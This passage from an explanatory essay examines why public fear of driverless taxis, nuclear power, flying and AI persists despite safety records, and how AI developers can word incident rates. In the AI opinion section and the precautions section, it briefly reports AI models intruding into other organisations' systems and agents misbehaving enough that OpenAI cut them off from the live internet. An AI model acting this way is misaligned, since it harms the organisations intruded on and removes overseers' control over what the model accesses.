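|---|---|---|---|
| Batur and Pendyala | Comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car | 72% of riders | 21% |
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding in one | 40% of riders | 5% |
| Kothari | Robotaxis should be legal | 52% of residents | 34% |
| Kothari | Would let their children ride in one | 30% of resident parents | 12% |

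The percentages for riders differ mainly because Batur and Pendyala counted people who were "somewhat comfortable" and Bishop did not. In both surveys, riding was associated with far more comfort than any other characteristic the researchers reported.

Riding may not have caused that comfort, because riders already differed from other people before their first ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18% of people with a graduate degree had ridden, compared with 3% of those with some college education. The share was 13% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1% among those over 64. People in the groups that ride most also tend to be more comfortable with the cars, even if they have never ridden in one.

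The whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could exist because people who were already comfortable were more likely to ride. About a quarter of the adults in that survey were comfortable riding alone, and 7% had ridden. If nearly all the riders came from that quarter, most would be comfortable now even if riding had not changed their minds. The comparison between cities has a similar weakness, because Waymo picked large, prosperous cities. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 44% of city dwellers were enthusiastic about driverless cars, against 20% of people in rural areas. To measure how riding affects comfort, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a first ride, ideally after offering free rides to some of them at random.

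Even if riding accounted for the entire 51-point difference in comfort between riders and non-riders, it would add only about 3.6 percentage points to national comfort, because only 7% of Americans have ridden. If 30% had ridden, comfort would rise from about 25% to about 36%, still a minority. So the national polls are not strong evidence against the familiarity view, because most people who answer them have had no chance to become familiar with the cars except through the news.

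People may also use a service they do not admire. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (October 2026) reports that the public's impression of Waymo declined that year while more people considered using it.

### Learning from rides and learning from news

Psychologists have found a reason why riders and non-riders diverge even when both reason in ordinary ways. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) gave a hundred students choices between two gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others clicked two unlabelled buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, then made one choice that counted.

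In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of those who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by clicking. Across the problems, students acted as though a rare outcome were more likely than it was if they had read about it, and less likely if they had learned by clicking. Researchers call this the description–experience gap.

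Part of the cause is small samples. The typical student clicked about fifteen times across both buttons, and someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). People also gave more weight to their latest clicks, which usually don't include a rare event. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled the later experiments and confirmed the gap, though it was smaller on average, at about ten percentage points. It was larger when one option was certain.

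Driverless taxis are a much more extreme case than the buttons. Suppose a regular customer takes a hundred trips of five miles each. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, her chance of being in one is about 0.03%, compared with about 0.2% at the benchmark rate for human drivers. If the car were ten times as dangerous as a human driver, her chance would be about 2%, so 98 customers in 100 would still finish their trips without an injury crash. Customers' comfort can't be a response to the crash rate, because a bad rate would have felt nearly the same.

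Riders do learn other things from their trips, such as how the car brakes and whether it waits for pedestrians. That may be useful evidence about ordinary driving, but not about rare failures. Judging from the experiments, riders should therefore calm down after a handful of trips, even if their confidence is unjustified. A rider who has a frightening trip should react strongly, because the trip is recent and makes up a large part of her experience. She may also stop riding, which would leave a more comfortable group of customers for the next survey.

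The students who read descriptions saw the probability of each outcome, but the crash stories that reach non-riders seldom give the crash rate. If people give too much weight to a rare event even when they know its probability, they probably won't give it less when they don't. This suggests that non-riders will stay worried as long as crashes make the news, however low the rate falls, which agrees with most of the national polls. However, the experiments used points and buttons, and nobody has yet shown that the gap they measured is what separates riders from non-riders.

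### Nuclear power

Long-run polls on nuclear power cover several accidents and the long quiet stretches between them, so they are a better test of whether a safety record changes opinion. In the mid-1970s, more Americans favoured building reactors than opposed it. Rosa and Dunlap (1994), in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion*, found that support weakened after Three Mile Island, opponents became the majority in the early 1980s, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster hardened opposition.

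Since 1994, Gallup has asked Americans whether they favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide the country's electricity. Support reached 62% in 2010, fell to 44% in 2016 and rose to 61% in 2025. No American reactor had a serious accident in those years, so the industry's growing domestic safety record cannot by itself explain both the fall and the recovery.

The fall came too late to be easily explained by the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. Gallup had finished a survey a few days before the accident, and 57% supported nuclear energy both then and a year later. Support fell most after 2013, which Gallup attributed to cheap gas and oil making energy seem less of a problem. It recovered after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices in 2022, when more people were also describing nuclear power as a source of electricity that does not warm the climate.

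Support for nuclear power fell further in Japan, where the accident happened. In Pew's surveys, the share of Japanese people who wanted to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power rose from 44% in 2011 to 70% in 2012. In February 2023, a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found a majority in favour of restarting reactors for the first time since the disaster, by 51% to 42%. Most of the reactors had stood idle for the whole period, so they had built up almost no new safety record to reassure people, but electricity bills had risen steeply.

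These polls measure whether people accept nuclear power more than how much they fear it. A Japanese voter may think a reactor is as dangerous as she thought it was in 2012 and now want it anyway. The polls do show that support does not follow the safety record or grow steadily the longer a country has had reactors. Support fell because of accidents and recovered because the alternatives were expensive.

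The best evidence that familiarity reduces fear comes from people who live near nuclear plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, has for years commissioned surveys of residents within ten miles of a reactor, and more than eight in ten typically have a favourable view of it. The pollsters leave out households with plant employees, but other residents still benefit from the taxes the plant pays. People who dread reactors are also less likely to move near one, so selection is as much of a problem here as it is with robotaxi riders. The description–experience gap is another possible explanation, since every resident has had thousands of quiet days, which are very little evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

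### Flying

Flying has a superb safety record, and a great many people have flown. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, estimated that a passenger's risk of dying worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a nearly fortyfold improvement.

Most people believe that flying is safe, which suggests that a long enough safety record can shape judgments of risk. But in Gallup's surveys of common fears, 20% of Americans still said they were afraid of flying in 1998 and 18% in 2001, after decades of safety improvements. The people who fear flying most tend to avoid it, so they miss the uneventful flights that might calm them.

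A single crash seems to change opinions of air safety more than a decade of safe flights does. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. It was the first major crash of an American airliner since 2009. The following month the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought air travel safe, down from 71% a year earlier. That is a modest drop after a disaster that dominated the news, so the long safety record probably limited it.

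Fear of this kind can also fade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that the extra driving lasted about a year and caused some 1,500 additional road deaths. People returned to flying after a year without another attack, not because a new statistic about the risk of hijacking had persuaded them. Time and tighter security may have reassured them as much as any reasoning from the safety record.

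### Artificial intelligence

Opinion on AI seems at first to be strong evidence against the view that familiarity reduces fear. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, a period when AI use spread enormously. Morning Consult also found that trust in AI fell as usage rose, and ranked AI the tenth most distrusted of the 198 business categories it tracks.

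The Pew figure for concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when most people first heard of the technology in its present form. It has since stayed between 50% and 52% through three years of rapid adoption.

Although the average stayed flat, age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. If using AI reduced concern, young adults' concern should have been among the first to fall.

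But the familiarity view is about fear of a technology that turns out to be safe, and AI did not have a clean safety record between 2021 and 2026. Companies disclosed their own failures, including intrusions by Anthropic's models into other organisations' systems. They also replaced their models every few months, so people could not get used to one stable product. Someone who became more worried over those years may have been responding to the evidence.

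Pew's question also covers much more than accidents. In June 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Young people who use AI every day may be worried because they have seen how much of an entry-level job it can do. If so, experience with AI would increase their concern, and a low number of incidents would not reduce it.

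## Whether people disbelieve the record or ask for more than it offers

Someone who refuses a driverless taxi after hearing how rarely these taxis crash may doubt the figures, or may believe them but want something more. Many Americans evidently doubt the figures or have never heard them, since very few people in YouGov's 2025 survey thought riding in a driverless car was safer than riding with an average driver. To learn what doubters would do if they believed the record, researchers ask people to assume a car is safe and then say whether they would ride in it.

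### Refusing a perfectly safe taxi

In March 2026 the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report polled 2,081 Americans about robotaxis. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (2026), 53% were unwilling to use one, and 42% still refused when asked to suppose that robotaxis were completely safe. If the 42% all came from the original 53%, only about one in five of the people who refused would change their minds if robotaxis were completely safe.

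Respondents also preferred a taxi with a driver to a robotaxi, by 56% to 12%. If the robotaxi was cheaper, 48% still preferred the driver, and 32% did even if it was both cheaper and guaranteed to be safe.

CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* (2026) concludes from the same poll that robotaxis will have to be "near-perfect". But two in five people in that poll turned down robotaxis even with a guarantee of perfect safety. Either something other than crashes matters to them, or they did not believe the guarantee. It is also unclear how firmly the 53% refused to ride, because hi-tech.ua describes them as "not willing" and CoMotion says they would "never" do so.

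People seem to bring their doubts into hypothetical questions. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 273 South Korean students to imagine a taxi ride, some with a human driver and others in a self-driving taxi. They described both as having the average safety of all human drivers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students rated their trust in the human's driving at 6.19 and in the machine's at 5.14. If they had fully accepted the description, the two scores should have been about the same.

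The students also felt more fear and dread about the self-driving taxi (6.44 against 3.45) and were less willing to ride in it (4.64 against 6.12). Fear accounted for about three times as much of the gap in willingness as lower trust did. But lower trust, not fear, accounted for the gap in how acceptable they found the risks of the trip. An earlier study of 292 Chinese students gave the same result for acceptability.

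Disbelief may therefore make the risk seem less acceptable, while fear may keep people out of the car. The students answered every question in one sitting, though, so the analysis can't show that trust or fear caused the other answers.

### How much safer a driverless car has to be

Another approach is to ask which death rates people would accept. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Each person saw eight possible death rates for either human-driven or self-driving cars, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. They rated each one impossible to accept, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable.

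The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. As deaths became rarer, the share of people who accepted the rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the rate:

share who accept = *a* − *b* × log(death rate)

They fitted one such line for human-driven cars and another for self-driving cars, then read off each line the death rate that half of the people would accept. Dividing the human-driven rate by the self-driving rate shows how many times safer the self-driving cars had to be.

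| Road deaths a year per million people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
| Rate half would accept from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

At the halfway point, the ratio is about 4.5 in South Korea and 4.2 in China. Averaged over acceptance levels from 30% to 80%, it is 5.5 and 4.7. For injuries it is lower, at 4.0 and 2.4. The researchers summarise the result for deaths as a demand that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe.

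ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* misreads that summary by applying it to the world's actual death rate of 17.4 per 100,000, which gives an acceptable rate of three to five. The people surveyed did not accept the actual rate even for human drivers. Half of the South Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be about 38 times safer than existing roads, and half of the Chinese wanted them to be about 376 times safer.

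The larger multiples are less reliable than the ratio of four or five. Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that few people intuitively grasp the difference between one death per million and one per 10 million. This difficulty would distort the answers about both kinds of car, so some of the error should cancel out in the ratio between them.

The researchers then tested the ratio by telling 120 South Korean students that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. These students rated its risks as acceptable as earlier students had rated those of a human-driven taxi (4.61 against 4.62). They were also about as willing to ride in it (5.58 against 6.04, a difference that could be due to chance). But they still felt more fear and dread (5.36 against 3.51). A good enough safety record seems able to lead people to accept the risks without removing their fear.

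Waymo already meets a standard of this kind for injuries, with a crash rate between five and six times lower than its benchmark for human drivers. If Americans wanted the same margin and believed the figures, they should have become more accepting of driverless cars by now. But far more people in YouGov's survey expected driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries than to reduce them, so disbelief or ignorance of the record probably explains a good deal of the resistance in the United States. The comparison is loose because the standard comes from two Asian countries and Americans may want a larger margin.

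### Drivers who think they are better than average

A car that crashes as often as the average driver has little appeal to people who think they drive much better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested whether this belief makes people demand more safety from driverless cars. They asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. All participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

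The median answer to that last question was 66%. Suppose the average driver would have 10 accidents over some distance and a self-driving car would have 5. A driver who gives that answer thinks she would have only 3.4, so she will conclude that switching raises her risk by almost half. She accepts the car's record, and refusing to switch makes sense if she is right about her own driving.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated for RAND in 2017 that allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for nearly perfect ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years. That depends on people using the cars, and only 11% of respondents were willing to ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver.

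People who rated themselves above a given level of safety were much less likely to accept a self-driving car at that level. For cars 50%, 75% or 90% safer than average, their odds of accepting were about a quarter of other people's. The method may have produced some of this link, because people answered both questions on a slider from 0 to 100 and may have chosen similar positions.

Most drivers can be right to think they are safer than average. If two drivers in ten have five crashes each and the other eight have none, the average is one crash, and those eight are safer than average. Shariff and colleagues avoided this problem in a second survey of 896 Americans by asking each person what percentage of drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, but the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76%.

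The link with the required standard was weaker in this survey but still present. The question about that standard may also have confused people, because its examples described reductions in the risk of death, while they had to answer with a ranking among drivers.

In both surveys, people were more willing to ride with a human than with a machine described as equally safe, at least when the stated safety was high. Shariff and colleagues link this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform as well as people.

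An experiment with 1,925 people on Mechanical Turk tested whether inflated self-ratings cause the demand for safety. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. On average, this group ranked themselves at the 61st percentile of safe drivers, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also set a lower standard for a human driver than the others did, but the two groups' standards for a self-driving car did not differ significantly. Across the whole experiment, the standard was the 79th percentile for a self-driving car and the 68th for a human.

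People who believe they drive unusually well also tend to demand a lot of driverless cars, but correcting that belief does not seem to lower their demands. Perhaps cautious people both rate their own driving highly and expect a lot from machines.

Waymo's figures are another reason to doubt that people's confidence in their own driving is the main obstacle. Its cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which makes them safer than the median American thinks she is as a driver. A driver who believed both numbers would expect to be safer in the taxi, so if she still refused to ride, her reason would have to be something other than her own crash risk.

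### Risks people choose and risks others impose

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on nuclear reactors, argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that people hold some technologies to a much higher safety standard than others. He estimated the deaths per hour from various activities and the benefits people gained from them. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain that his method, known as revealed preference, assumes society has already reached a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of existing technologies. Under that assumption, accident statistics show which risks people accept.

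Starr concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them, such as electric power. If so, electric power could be many times safer than skiing and still fall short of what the public wants.

Later researchers doubted the figure. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked Starr's analysis in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how the data were handled. The 1978 study of thirty hazards challenged his assumption that people accept the risks they live with. People may live with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative, and the study's raters thought most current risks were too high. The surveys in China and South Korea support this objection, since half of the respondents would accept only a small fraction of their country's current road deaths.

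The 1978 study also found signs of a double standard, but people set stricter standards for hazards that were less familiar or less controllable as well as for those they had not chosen, and these qualities tend to go together. The criticism therefore undermines the factor of a thousand, but not the claim that people hold some hazards to a stricter standard.

Driverless taxis offer a rough test of how much choice matters, because passengers choose the risk and pedestrians don't. In Batur and Pendyala's 2026 survey, 24.7% of Americans were comfortable with riding alone in a self-driving car and 22.0% with walking or cycling near one. The small difference suggests that choice matters much less here than Starr's figure implies, though comfort is only an indirect measure of what people would accept.

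Lack of control may matter more. Three in four people in the same survey, riders as much as others, wanted the option of taking manual control if something went wrong. Passengers in Waymo's taxis cannot take the wheel, so uneventful trips without control do not seem to reduce the wish for it. In the March 2026 poll, 84% opposed removing the driver or safety operator, but that part of the poll was about Tesla's robotaxis, which people distrusted.

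People who want control may still believe the safety record. Someone can buy a fire extinguisher without expecting a fire, and the survey question was about a hypothetical case in which something had gone wrong. People also don't always insist on control before they ride, since the riders who wanted an override had ridden anyway.

People may care about how a harm happens as well as how often. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which participants chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants chose the first, although it was almost twice as likely to fail them. Koehler and Gershoff call this betrayal aversion, a dislike of harm from something meant to protect. A car that its makers promote as a lifesaver may provoke the same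 reaction when it kills someone.

### Whether the standard rises as harm becomes rarer

If people judge danger by comparison with what they have recently seen, a safer technology could make them notice smaller faults. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces for half a second each and asked whether each face was a threat. The faces ranged in sixty steps from least to most threatening, based on other people's ratings.

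Half of the first 200 faces came from the threatening end of the scale. One group of students continued to see this mixture. For the other group, the researchers cut the share of threatening faces in stages to 6%, or about 27 of the last 450 faces. The first group judged faces the same way at the end as at the beginning, while the second group began to call some milder faces threatening that they would earlier have judged harmless.

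The same pattern appeared when 21 students decided whether 1,000 dots were blue, and when 84 students acted as an ethics board for 240 proposed experiments. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected ambiguous ones more often. In the dot experiments, warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift, and offering a prize for consistency only reduced it.

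The same process could affect driverless cars. As injuries become rarer, residents might start to count a car that hesitates at a junction or blocks a driveway as a safety problem. Complaints could then stay steady while the injury rate fell. Levari and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why many people think the world is getting worse when it is improving.

The effect depends on whether people get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier experiment. When the researchers told them after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer ambiguous dots blue. They could see that most of their mistakes were false alarms, so they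 became more cautious about saying "blue".

Evidence from the road is weaker still. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people looked for hazards in moving road scenes. When hazards became rare and nobody gave feedback, people did not reliably start to see more of them. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor) reports that the tendency to see more of something as it becomes rare seems to appear in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that social expectations play a part.

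The students saw every face, so the mixture did become milder. But people who learn about robotaxis from the news see the cases that reporters choose, and the proportion of alarming stories may not fall at all. The experiments also measured which cases people call threats, not how afraid they are or how often they expect a crash.

The best evidence from real technologies suggests that people's standards do not rise as fast as safety improves. Many of the thirty hazards became safer between the 1978 study and its 2013 repeat, and the 2013 raters found far more of the risks acceptable. If standards had kept pace with safety, the two groups should have accepted about the same share. The groups were not closely matched, however, which weakens the comparison.

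A rising standard is not always a mistake either. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should call more bananas ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Airlines and their regulators deliberately look more closely at near misses now that crashes are rare. A resident who does the same with robotaxis is mistaken only if she concludes from her longer list of incidents that the cars have become more dangerous.

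### Errors to correct or values to respect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks government policy should correct many of the fears that persist for these reasons. He argues that when people can easily picture a terrible outcome, they tend to react to how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is, and that laws based on such reactions waste money and lives. He would rely more on experts who weigh costs against benefits. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) describes people as sometimes afraid when there is no significant danger and sometimes indifferent to serious risks. He attributes both to bounded rationality, the limits on how well people process information.

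Dan Kahan, the legal scholar who developed cultural cognition, objected to Sunstein's theory in a 2005 Balkinization blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, calling it the "irrational weigher model" because it treats ordinary people as bad at weighing costs and benefits. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) argues that people's views of risk express their ideas of a good society, and that expert cost-benefit analysis cuts the law off from those ideas. A person who fears nuclear power, for example, may also be objecting to the kind of society that large, centrally managed industries create.

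Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality. If people believe a reactor is dangerous because their friends do, the belief may be as mistaken as one that comes from a vivid news story. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that anyone genuinely committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss public views as mistakes, because the public's disagreements with expert regulators may reflect values.

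Sunstein's view works well for the Americans who drove instead of flying after September 2001. They wanted to arrive alive, but driving was more dangerous. Most would presumably have flown if they had compared the risks correctly, so correcting their error would have served their own aims. The view works less well for the 32% who would choose a human driver over a cheaper, guaranteed-safe robotaxi. They can't be neglecting a small crash risk, because the pollsters set the risk to zero. Some may want to protect drivers' jobs or enjoy the company, and those preferences aren't errors for a government to correct.

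The manual override that three in four Americans want is a better example for Kahan and Slovic's argument. Suppose passengers who can grab the wheel cause slightly more crashes than they prevent. A regulator who counted only injuries would forbid the override. Citizens might reasonably reply that they would rather accept a little more danger than give a machine final control, much as people accept some risk for other freedoms.

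But if those passengers' cars also hit more pedestrians, the choice harms people who had no part in it. And if most supporters want the override because they think it prevents crashes, the regulator would be respecting a mistaken belief more than a value. Kahan and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, since they want procedures that make regulation both rational and respectful of different worldviews. They concede that the best defence of Sunstein's approach may be that leaving risk to experts keeps cultural conflict out of the law.

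Researchers could test whether a particular fear depends on a false belief by giving people a safety record that they accept as accurate and seeing whether they still object. People who drop their objection were mistaken about the danger, as Sunstein supposes, and those who keep it want something else. The March 2026 poll, a crude version of this test, suggests that both groups exist and that the second is larger. Researchers could also offer people an override or a local vote while leaving the crash rate unchanged. If people's estimates of the crash risk then fell, that would be good evidence for Kahan and Slovic's view that the estimates had reflected a wish for control.

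Neither experiment could show how much a government should defer to an objection that people still hold after getting accurate information, or how many injuries to other people a majority may accept to get its way. Sunstein and his critics would disagree on both questions even if they agreed on every crash statistic.

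## How AI developers can report incident rates

An AI developer can help people base their objections on its actual safety record, partly by wording its figures well, though it can't settle how far a government should defer to those objections. Researchers have tested the wording of safety messages since about 1990, but mostly for chemical plants, asbestos, phone masts and official statistics, so AI developers have to draw on work from other subjects.

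### Comparisons with familiar risks

Most people understand three feet but not a lifetime risk of 0.047, according to *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*. It is part of a manual that Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote in 1988 to help chemical plant managers talk to their neighbours. The manual ranked 14 kinds of risk comparison by how well the public would accept them. Comparing a risk with its own earlier level or with an official standard ranked near the top, and comparing the risk from a factory's emissions with the risk from lightning ranked near the bottom. The ranking was based on the writers' experience, not on tests.

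In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four groups to judge 14 statements from the manual. Participants imagined that a friend managed a factory that used ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, and wanted advice on explaining its risks to local residents. Their judgments did not correlate with the manual's ranking, and they rated the comparison with unrelated risks fairly well.

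Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, replied that people in an angry town might react differently from someone advising a friend. Branden Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, therefore added a version in which the factory was in the participant's own town, its safety was in dispute, and the manager was a stranger. The answers of more than 200 New Jersey residents still did not produce a ranking like the manual's, and the residents disagreed so much that no single ranking would have suited them all.

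People can like a risk comparison without changing their minds because of it. Slovic, Kraus and Covello described an experiment in which 117 people acted as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All were told that three years at the school carried a lifetime risk of 0.23 deaths per million students. Some also saw a table listing the higher risks of smoking, diet drinks, peanut butter and living in a brick house, and others saw both the table and a critic's reply to it.

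| What the jurors read | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Share finding the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The critic conceded that the risk might be very low, but he argued that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, and that the children had not chosen theirs. These arguments cancelled the effect of the table. Johnson (2002) repeated the trial in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* and found much smaller effects for both the comparison and the criticism. The criticism lost most of its effect if the company's expert had already raised and answered the likely objections.

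*Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003), a summary of Johnson's experiments for New Jersey's environment department, concludes that comparisons have modest to weak effects on how people see a risk. General beliefs, such as that any exposure to a carcinogen eventually causes cancer, mattered more. In one experiment, a comparison led people to rate a factory's benefits higher but not its risks lower. In another, people who lived near factories were just as worried when a chemical in their water source was slightly below the legal standard as when it was slightly above it.

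Johnson's participants wanted comparisons that could help them choose, such as between tap water and bottled water. They also responded well to promises to keep reducing a risk, and cared more about what was being done than about the size of the risk. An AI developer could compare its agents' errors with those of people doing the same work, since customers have to choose between the two. A comparison with lightning would not help them choose, and a critic could easily rebut it.

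### Announcing precautions

Telling people about a precaution can also suggest that there is something to fear. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this at the University of Innsbruck with 246 people, who read a short text about electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and masts. All four versions of the text said that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. Three added a precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or tightening limits tenfold, as Switzerland had done.

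Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a seven-point scale. Those who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not, though for one of the three precautions the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second experiment, 84 people read a text with or without a sentence about involving residents in deciding where to put masts. Those who read the sentence trusted public health protection less.

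Wiedemann and Schütz called for more experiments before anyone drew practical conclusions. The effects were small, and the participants were mostly young people who read one short text. Later studies have mostly found the same effect, according to *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*. But in one of them, brochures about electromagnetic fields raised perceived risk whether or not they mentioned precautions, so drawing attention to a hazard may be enough to make it seem riskier.

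Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, considered whether precautionary messages make people suspicious because they seem inconsistent. In the Innsbruck text, for example, the commission called the limits adequate and then recommended staying below them. A reader could reasonably conclude that the commission was less sure than it claimed. If a precaution reveals what experts privately think, feeling more threatened may be the correct response.

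The result on public involvement seems to conflict with Slovic's finding that a citizens' board raised trust in a nuclear plant. The difference may be that Slovic's board could close the plant, whereas the Innsbruck text stated only that many local authorities thought residents should be involved. The power to stop something may do more for trust than a promise of consultation.

AI developers face the same difficulty whenever they describe a new safeguard. After its agents misbehaved in 2026, OpenAI announced that it had blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Readers who had not followed the story also learned that the models had previously had access. OpenAI was right to announce the change, because readers need both facts, but it should not expect the news to calm them.

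### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

The same rate can seem large or small depending on how it is expressed. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a set of guidelines based on experiments, reports that a risk seemed lowest as a percentage and progressively higher as "x out of 100", "x out of 1,000" and "1 in x". The guidelines suggest giving both a percentage and a frequency with a large denominator. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* adds that frequencies can make people overemphasise a risk because they imagine the people counted in the numerator.

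Readers also need to know which group and period a percentage covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends sentences such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". The sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leaves out the group and the period.

These findings may not hold for AI incidents, because the COVID-19 experiments tested no risk smaller than 1 in 10,000. A rate of 0.2 incidents per million tasks is 1 in 5 million, which is 500 times rarer. The closest evidence is the asbestos trial, which suggests that very small numbers don't always seem small. More than half of the jurors who were given the figure of 0.23 deaths per million on its own found the company guilty.

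Many companies fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested how uncertainty affects trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, which was 1,484,000 for unemployment. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

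On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when the report gave no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the writers of the report was about 4.6 with or without the range, and 4.2 with the sentence. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the numbers slightly and trust in the source hardly at all. In a later field test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding a range did not reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

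Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in an experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of people in earlier American studies of environmental risks took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

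These results may not fully apply to AI companies, because the BBC readers rated the statisticians 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness and few people trust AI companies that much. In another of the experiments, people did not see a number as more uncertain when its range was four times as wide, so a company that gives a range may need to explain whether it is wide or narrow.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) reports that after chatbot users received real-time risk warnings, they thought the chatbot's answers were less consistently correct than before, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. The study compared two periods, so something other than the warnings could have caused the difference. If the warnings did cause it, specific information made people check answers more carefully without changing their general attitude to the technology.

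### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15%, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare and did not mention how many users it had.

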